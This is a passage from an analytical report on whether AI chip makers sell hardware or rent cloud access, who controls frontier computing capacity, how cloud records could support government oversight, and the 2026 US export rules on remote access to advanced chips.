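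Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2026 that Amazon might well sell racks of its chips to outsiders. He put the annual revenue rate of its chip business, which includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips, at over $20 billion. Amazon keeps most of the chips in its own data centers, but Jassy estimated that the rate would be about $50 billion if it sold them the way other chip makers do.

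The financial case for selling is stronger for Amazon than it was for Google. Amazon plans to invest 36% more in 2026 than its operations bring in. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, which is 12% to 18% more than its operations brought in over the year to March. If customers bought their own Trainium racks, Amazon would have to spend less. But it would give up rent while customers are accepting high prices, and it would have to support its software on machines it doesn't control.

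Microsoft has done the least to offer its chips to outside customers. It introduced its first Maia chip in November 2023 and the Maia 200 in January 2026, and it uses them mainly to run its own AI services and the OpenAI models it hosts. Customers of those services may use Maia chips without knowing it, but Microsoft is closer to keeping the chips for itself than to renting them out. Tom's Hardware reports that it has also turned to Intel's foundry to make some of them, which could add to its supply. Microsoft started later than Google and Amazon, so it has had far less time to find outside users.

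Unlike Nvidia in 2023, the three hyperscalers already had data centers and enough work of their own to keep a new chip busy. A company in that position can use a flawed first design for its own tasks while its engineers improve it, even if it has no customers for the chip.

### AMD

AMD sells its data-center GPUs to cloud companies and developers. It runs a small cloud service where programmers can test its GPUs, but has not tried to build a large one. In 2025 it bought ZT Systems, which designed and built servers for hyperscalers, for $4.9 billion. It then agreed to sell ZT's factories to Sanmina, a contract manufacturer, and kept the engineers who design racks. AMD therefore wants to sell whole racks, as Nvidia does, but not to assemble or operate them.

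AMD is in a weaker position than Nvidia, so it has used warrants for its own shares to win orders, first from OpenAI and then, in a similar deal in February 2026, from Meta. Each deal covers up to 6 GW. Renting out GPUs itself would be a poor substitute for such deals, because AMD would be competing with Microsoft, Oracle and Meta, which it needs as customers more than Nvidia does.

### Groq and Cerebras

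Groq had trouble selling cards because a single card was of little use. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded the company in 2016 to make a chip for very fast inference. The chip is fast because it keeps a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself instead of in HBM, but that memory holds only about 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs at least 300 of the chips, and Groq used 576 for its public demonstrations. One 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 can hold the same model, though it answers more slowly.

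Groq's cards sold for about $20,000 each through an electronics distributor. A customer who wanted to try that model on its own hardware would have had to spend at least $6 million on cards from a little-known company. In early 2024 Groq opened GroqCloud, where developers pay a small amount for each token a model reads or writes. In April, Ross said the company no longer sold hardware in the ordinary way. Customers who wanted very large installations could become partners in a data center. Aramco Digital, part of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, was doing this.

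The change won Groq many more users, but it also meant that Groq could grow only as fast as it found buildings and power, a problem that companies selling cards leave to their customers. In July 2025 The Information reported that Groq had cut its revenue forecast for the year from $2 billion to $500 million, partly because it lacked data-center space in places where it wanted to install more chips.

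On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to its inference technology and that Ross, the company's president and other staff would join Nvidia. Press reports put the deal's value at about $20 billion, almost three times Groq's September valuation. Groq continued as a separate company with a new chief executive and kept GroqCloud running. In March 2026 Nvidia announced racks of Groq-designed chips to sell alongside its Rubin GPUs. Groq had stopped selling its hardware, so Nvidia was bringing the design back to the market, and its customers were already used to buying whole racks.

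Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer and builds a computer around it. It sold these computers for several years, but few organizations were willing to buy one. In the first half of 2024, the Emirati technology company G42 provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue. In August 2024, Cerebras opened its own inference cloud, which let it reach software companies that would never install such a machine themselves.

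In Cerebras's largest announced contract, signed in January 2026, OpenAI agreed to use 750 MW of its computing capacity through the cloud until the end of 2028. Press reports valued the deal at over $10 billion. At the end of June Cerebras had $25.4 billion of contracted future revenue, according to Webull, an investor site. None of that revenue is from hyperscalers. Cerebras expects its service to be fully available through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, in the first quarter of 2027. Like Nvidia with DGX Cloud, it will then reach customers through a hyperscaler that designs competing chips, but it is much smaller than Nvidia and so less of a threat to Amazon.

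The two start-ups had similar reasons to offer cloud access, but Cerebras kept selling systems while Groq mostly stopped. Cerebras could keep selling them because a single system is useful on its own for many tasks and one customer, G42, was willing to buy in bulk.

### What the choices have in common

The table shows each maker's choice and the conditions it faced in late 2026, except for Groq, whose conditions are from 2024, when it switched.

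| Maker | Choice | Market position | Software | Capital | Customers' alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells; tried a cloud from 2023 to 2025 | Dominant | The industry's standard | Large, but too little to house its whole output | Few until supply catches up |
| AMD | Sells | Second in GPUs, far behind | Supports the standard frameworks | Moderate | Nvidia, and hyperscalers' own chips |
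| Google | Rented from 2018; also sells from 2026 | Strongest of the hyperscalers' own chips | Its own, now with better PyTorch support | Very large, but stretched | Nvidia, Amazon |
| Amazon | Rents | Large, with one main outside user | Its own | Very large, but stretched | Nvidia, Google |
| Microsoft | Mostly keeps | Small | Its own | Very large | Nvidia, for most work |
| Cerebras | Sold first; also rents from 2024 | Specialist in fast inference | Its own | Small | Nvidia, for most work |
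| Groq | Sold first; rents from 2024 | Specialist in fast inference | Its own | Small | Nvidia, for most work |

Nvidia, the strongest chip maker, and AMD, a much weaker one, both sell hardware, so market position alone does not determine whether a maker sells chips or cloud access. Customers already know how to run both companies' hardware. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, has been in use since 2007, and AMD has spent years making its GPUs work with the same frameworks. All the makers with less familiar chips have relied on cloud access to win outside users, because it lets customers try the hardware cheaply and leaves the difficult software to the maker.

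Groq turned to selling cloud access, even though small companies have a financial reason to sell chips instead, since the buyer then pays for the data center. Its missed forecast showed that it had too little money to be a cloud company, but it could not find enough customers willing to buy its chips. For a start-up, customers' freedom to choose Nvidia mattered more than the cost of data centers. Capital matters more once a chip has proved itself. Google, for example, started selling TPUs when it already had TPU customers and more demand than its data centers could handle.

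Most of the table also fits a simpler explanation, which is that companies that already owned clouds began by using their chips themselves, while the others began by selling them. Seven makers are too few to separate the effect of already owning a cloud from the effects of software, money and market position, which tend to go together. The explanation also doesn't account for the switches, which have gone in both directions. No hyperscaler has given up renting in order to sell, and even Google's hardware sales add to a cloud business several times their size.

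Amazon is likely to be the next maker to face the choice of whether to sell its chips. Like Google in early 2026, it has a chip that a frontier developer uses on a very large scale, more demand than its data centers can easily meet, and a chief executive who is openly considering sales. But its customer base is narrower than Google's. If Anthropic were the only company ready to buy Trainium racks in quantity, selling them would save Amazon some capital but bring it few new customers.

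## Who controls frontier compute when chips are sold, and when they are rented?

A company that buys AI chips decides who uses them and for what, and the seller's remaining power is mostly over future deliveries. The owner of rented chips can choose its customers, see how much computing each one uses and cut them off. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity and rented almost all of it.

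### Five powers

Control over chips consists of several powers, which different companies can hold. The table compares hardware sales, cloud access and long leases. In a long lease, such as OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio, a tenant rents a whole site for many years and fills it with chips that it buys or leases.

| Power | Hardware sale | Cloud access | Long lease of a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets scarce chips | Chip maker | Cloud company, once it has chips | Chip maker for the chips, landlord for the building |
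| Deciding who uses them | Buyer | Cloud company picks the customers, who pick the work | Tenant |
| Seeing how they are used | Buyer | Cloud company sees the amount and pattern of use | Tenant; the landlord sees the electricity use |
| Cutting off access | Nobody quickly; the maker can refuse later orders | Cloud company | Landlord, after a default |
| Keeping them after a default | Buyer's lenders | Cloud company, if the customer defaults | Landlord keeps the building; the chips' owner or lender takes the chips |

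The chip maker's power to choose its buyers also affects renters, because most cloud companies have to buy their chips from other companies. Google and Amazon are partial exceptions, since they design some of their own.

A cloud company can end a customer's access within minutes by revoking the customer's credentials, though the contract may limit when it can do this. A landlord has to wait for a default and then usually give the tenant time to pay. A chip maker can't take back chips it has sold, but it can stop supplying software support and new hardware, which matters a lot to a customer that needs a new generation every year or two.

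Renters also face a risk from the owner's debts. A cloud company may have pledged its chips as collateral for loans, so if the company fails, its lenders could take over machines that paying customers rely on.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That implies a world total of around 20 million, of which the five companies owned about 14 million.

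Neoclouds are probably the most important owners after the hyperscalers. CoreWeave, the largest, has 850 MW of active data centers, and Epoch AI thinks it probably owned more computing capacity than xAI at the end of 2025. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales that year went to projects that governments outside the United States support or arrange, but companies seem to own most of those chips too.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who controls chips in practice, not who legally owns them. For example, it will count the Hyperion campus as Meta's, although Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl's funds. The data mostly record chips when the maker delivers them, which can be weeks or months before they start running.

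Frontier model developers use much less computing capacity than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI estimated the capacity that five of these developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
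| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Together the leading developers used about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world total. Most of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, other companies' products and smaller developers' models. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years, and that their compute could then grow only as fast as world chip production.

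The OpenAI figures are the most reliable because the company has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, which rose from 0.2 at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. The Anthropic estimate relies on 1.4 GW from an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, compared with OpenAI's $16.3 billion, which suggests that Anthropic had even less capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it. The table is also a year old. In November 2026, New Carlisle alone had 1.04 GW running, about three-quarters of the memo's figure for all of Anthropic's sites.

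AI companies rent compute largely because building it requires so much money up front. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 GW that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build, more than four times the company's cloud bill for that year.

Renters don't always control the capacity they pay for. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and Anthropic pays for the computing. That computing was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025, and Anthropic may be unable to move those chips to research. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, but it pays for the chips itself. That fleet could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own.

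### What OpenAI gains and owes in Ohio

A developer that rents from a hyperscaler often competes with its supplier. Google, for example, rents TPUs to Anthropic but gives its own frontier models priority for its computing capacity. Renting at short notice is also expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter of 2026. Lilly interprets the Ohio lease as a way for OpenAI to rely less on hyperscalers.

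At the Ohio site, OpenAI would decide what every chip does. It could move the whole site from inference to training without asking a cloud company, and no cloud company would see its usage records. SB Energy couldn't offer the buildings to a competitor while OpenAI paid its rent. OpenAI would have more control than if it rented from a cloud company, but it would also have three sets of obligations, two of them to Nvidia.

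At the average rate in SB Energy's contracts, OpenAI would owe about $20 billion a year in rent on all 8 GW. That is more than its cloud bill in 2025, and the rent does not cover servers or chips.

If Nvidia made any payment under its guarantee, OpenAI would have to repay it. Nvidia could also take over the lease after a default, so it might end up with the site. The guarantee on each building can last up to 20 years (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*).

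OpenAI's third obligation is to use Nvidia's chips. CNA describes Nvidia as the exclusive supplier for the whole campus, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, citing people familiar with the deal, limits the exclusivity to the first half of the site. Even if it covers only the first half, most of the AMD chips that OpenAI has agreed to deploy would have to go elsewhere until the second half opens. If Nvidia also finances OpenAI's purchases, as the companies have discussed, then as a lender it would probably have a claim on the chips.

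Hindustan Times also reports that the commerce and energy secretaries were deeply involved in the project, part of which is on federal land.

Anthropic's plan to lease computing capacity from its partners would give it less independence, because the plan is closer to a cloud contract that covers whole sites.

### Who gets scarce chips

During a shortage, a seller has to choose which customers to supply, even if it charges them all the same price. Jensen Huang told analysts in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to customers whose data centers weren't ready. Nvidia now has some influence over which customers are ready, because it helps some of them by renting capacity from neoclouds and guaranteeing leases. In August 2026 it also joined six financial institutions in launching platforms meant to raise over $500 billion from outside investors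 for AI infrastructure.

Nvidia's sales have moved toward smaller customers. Neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought about 44% of its data-center products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from a little under a third a year earlier. Nvidia may have favored customers that don't design their own chips, but neoclouds may also have ordered more, and hyperscalers have been putting some of their money into their own chips. Sales figures alone can't show whether Nvidia favored some customers, because it doesn't publish orders it has refused or delayed.

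The evidence is clearer that Nvidia can influence how customers use chips they already own. In November 2026 it told data-center operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator that ignored this would keep its chips but risk its place in line for the next generation. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how effective the limit has been.

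Competition authorities have examined these powers without establishing that Nvidia withheld chips to harm a competitor. In June 2024 France's Autorité de la concurrence published an opinion on generative AI that listed supply restrictions and discriminatory treatment among the risks in the chip market. It was also concerned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and Nvidia's investments in clouds such as CoreWeave. In the United States, Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Justice Department officials were worried that Nvidia penalized buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia denied having received a subpoena.

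China has gone furthest in antitrust action against Nvidia. In September 2025 its market regulator announced that a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law and the conditions on its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions included supplying the Chinese market on fair terms. The regulator gave few details and made the announcement during trade talks with the United States, so the finding is weak evidence about Nvidia's conduct elsewhere.

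In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission also reported on cloud companies' power over AI developers, studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds, and some investors gained rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to switch clouds and could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information. The report didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

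### Why governments find rented computing easier to oversee

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than the data or ideas behind AI because large clusters are hard to hide, owners can exclude people from them, regulators can count chips, and few companies make the most advanced ones. Governments can use these properties to see who is building powerful models, steer computing power toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules.

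Cloud companies already do much of the work needed to oversee rented compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they secure their systems against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and act against customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can tell how much computing a job used, and whether it was training or inference, from information they largely already have, without anyone reading the customer's data.

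A cloud provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the customer could have performed at most 1.7 × 10^26 operations. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this customer might have crossed the threshold. The provider couldn't be sure, because real training runs achieve only part of the peak speed. At a third of it, the total would be about 6 × 10^25. Billing records are therefore better for ruling out large training runs than for proving that they happened.

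Patterns of use can also help a cloud provider distinguish training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while inference usually rises and falls with users' demand. If a customer appeared to be breaking a rule, the provider could question the customer and then suspend its account. If a company owned the chips, a regulator would need the company's cooperation or a court order to learn as much, and would have to seize the machines or cut their power to stop them.

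The 2023 order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Privacy is the most common objection to such schemes. Even without a job's contents, records of its size and timing can reveal when a company is training a new model. A cloud provider that develops its own models would be collecting this information about its competitors, a problem similar to one the Federal Trade Commission's staff raised. Heim and colleagues accept that privacy is a central difficulty and suggest collecting only a little information, and only about the largest users. That threshold would spare most customers, but it wouldn't protect OpenAI or Anthropic, whose computing is the most commercially sensitive.

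Oversight through cloud providers could also strengthen the five companies that own 71% of the capacity. Neoclouds would find compliance costs harder to bear, and regulators might prefer to deal with a few large firms. Those firms would also gain an official reason to refuse customers. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that using computing power to govern AI could concentrate power in governments as well as companies.

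The most serious limit is that an independent cloud cannot see chips a developer runs for itself. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use their own companies' chips, and they accounted for about 52% of the capacity in Epoch AI's table of developers. Any customer checks would be a company checking itself. The 8 GW Ohio campus would put OpenAI partly in the same position, since SB Energy will be only a landlord and the campus would have more than four times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Governments could still require developers to report on themselves, but they would have no cloud company's records to check the reports against.

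### How export law treats a sale and a rental

For years US export law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but left renting them largely open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity sends none of these to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could apparently rent one in Malaysia.

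In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to export advanced chips anywhere if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule didn't state whether this requirement covered rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which attributes this mainly to data centers serving Chinese customers and partly to smuggling. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

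Two measures in 2026 began to close the gap. The conditions for selling certain chips to China, published in January, require the Chinese buyer to screen its users and prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). On May 31, BIS confirmed in guidance that the license requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace each buyer's ultimate owner. Data centers already running such chips could continue for the time being (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

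On November 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced direct restrictions on renting chips, in an interim final rule that took effect four days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".

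The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies a significant volume of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

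The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the limit, as do 334 B200s. A cluster that size draws about a megawatt. OpenAI used about 2,300 times as much at the end of 2025. BIS is therefore restricting much more than frontier training, including most commercially useful amounts of inference.

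Exporters must check their customers' customers by collecting records of each data center's own screening, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of its users. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that uses the data center to train models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

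The rule gives the US government some continuing control over who may use American chips that foreign buyers already own. A foreign data center that starts renting more than a threshold amount of capacity to Chinese companies after buying its chips needs a license for the change, even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters must warn buyers of this at the time of sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions.

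BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule always applied to data centers where a Chinese company was the main remote user, using more than half of the computing. It wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Lawyers dispute this reading, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Nvidia's 51% limit seems to follow the same test, but meeting it offers little protection under the new threshold. A data center with 100 MW of computers could hold about 48,000 Blackwell GPUs. If it rented 49% of them to Chinese companies, it would meet Nvidia's limit but still reach about 70 times the new threshold.

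### What the November rule leaves open

Chinese companies can still rent advanced chips inside the United States under this rule. BIS regulates exports, and a chip in an American data center hasn't left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover renting there. The eight largest sites described earlier are all American. Unless another law applies, the cloud companies best able to check and suspend customers can therefore decide whether to serve Chinese developers, though a chip shortage and political risk may discourage them.

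Small-scale renting also remains legal. The threshold covers all the Chinese customers of one data center, or of several that work as a linked system, so a company could rent a few hundred H100s from each of several unrelated operators. It couldn't easily combine the chips for one large training run, because connecting the data centers would probably make them count as a linked system. It could still use the chips for separate experiments or to serve a model to users.

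The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Recommendation systems use large numbers of the same GPUs that train language models, and a data center that rents them out would have to confirm that the customer had not switched to other work. Usage records could reveal an obvious switch, but detecting a subtler one would require a closer look, which brings back the privacy objection.

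BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, the parameters of a trained model. It had never enforced that control. The new rule restricts access to the chips, so a Chinese company that legally trains a model on rented chips can take the model back to China.

Another part of the rule favors American cloud companies over foreign ones. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the recipient's parent company is American and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a license to receive chips that Microsoft can install nearby without one. The limit on Chinese customers applies to American companies too, but the license requirement could still increase the hyperscalers' share of the world's computing.

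The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without that law. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. A successful legal challenge might remove the limits on services but leave those on shipments, so chips would again be easier to control when they are sold than afterward.
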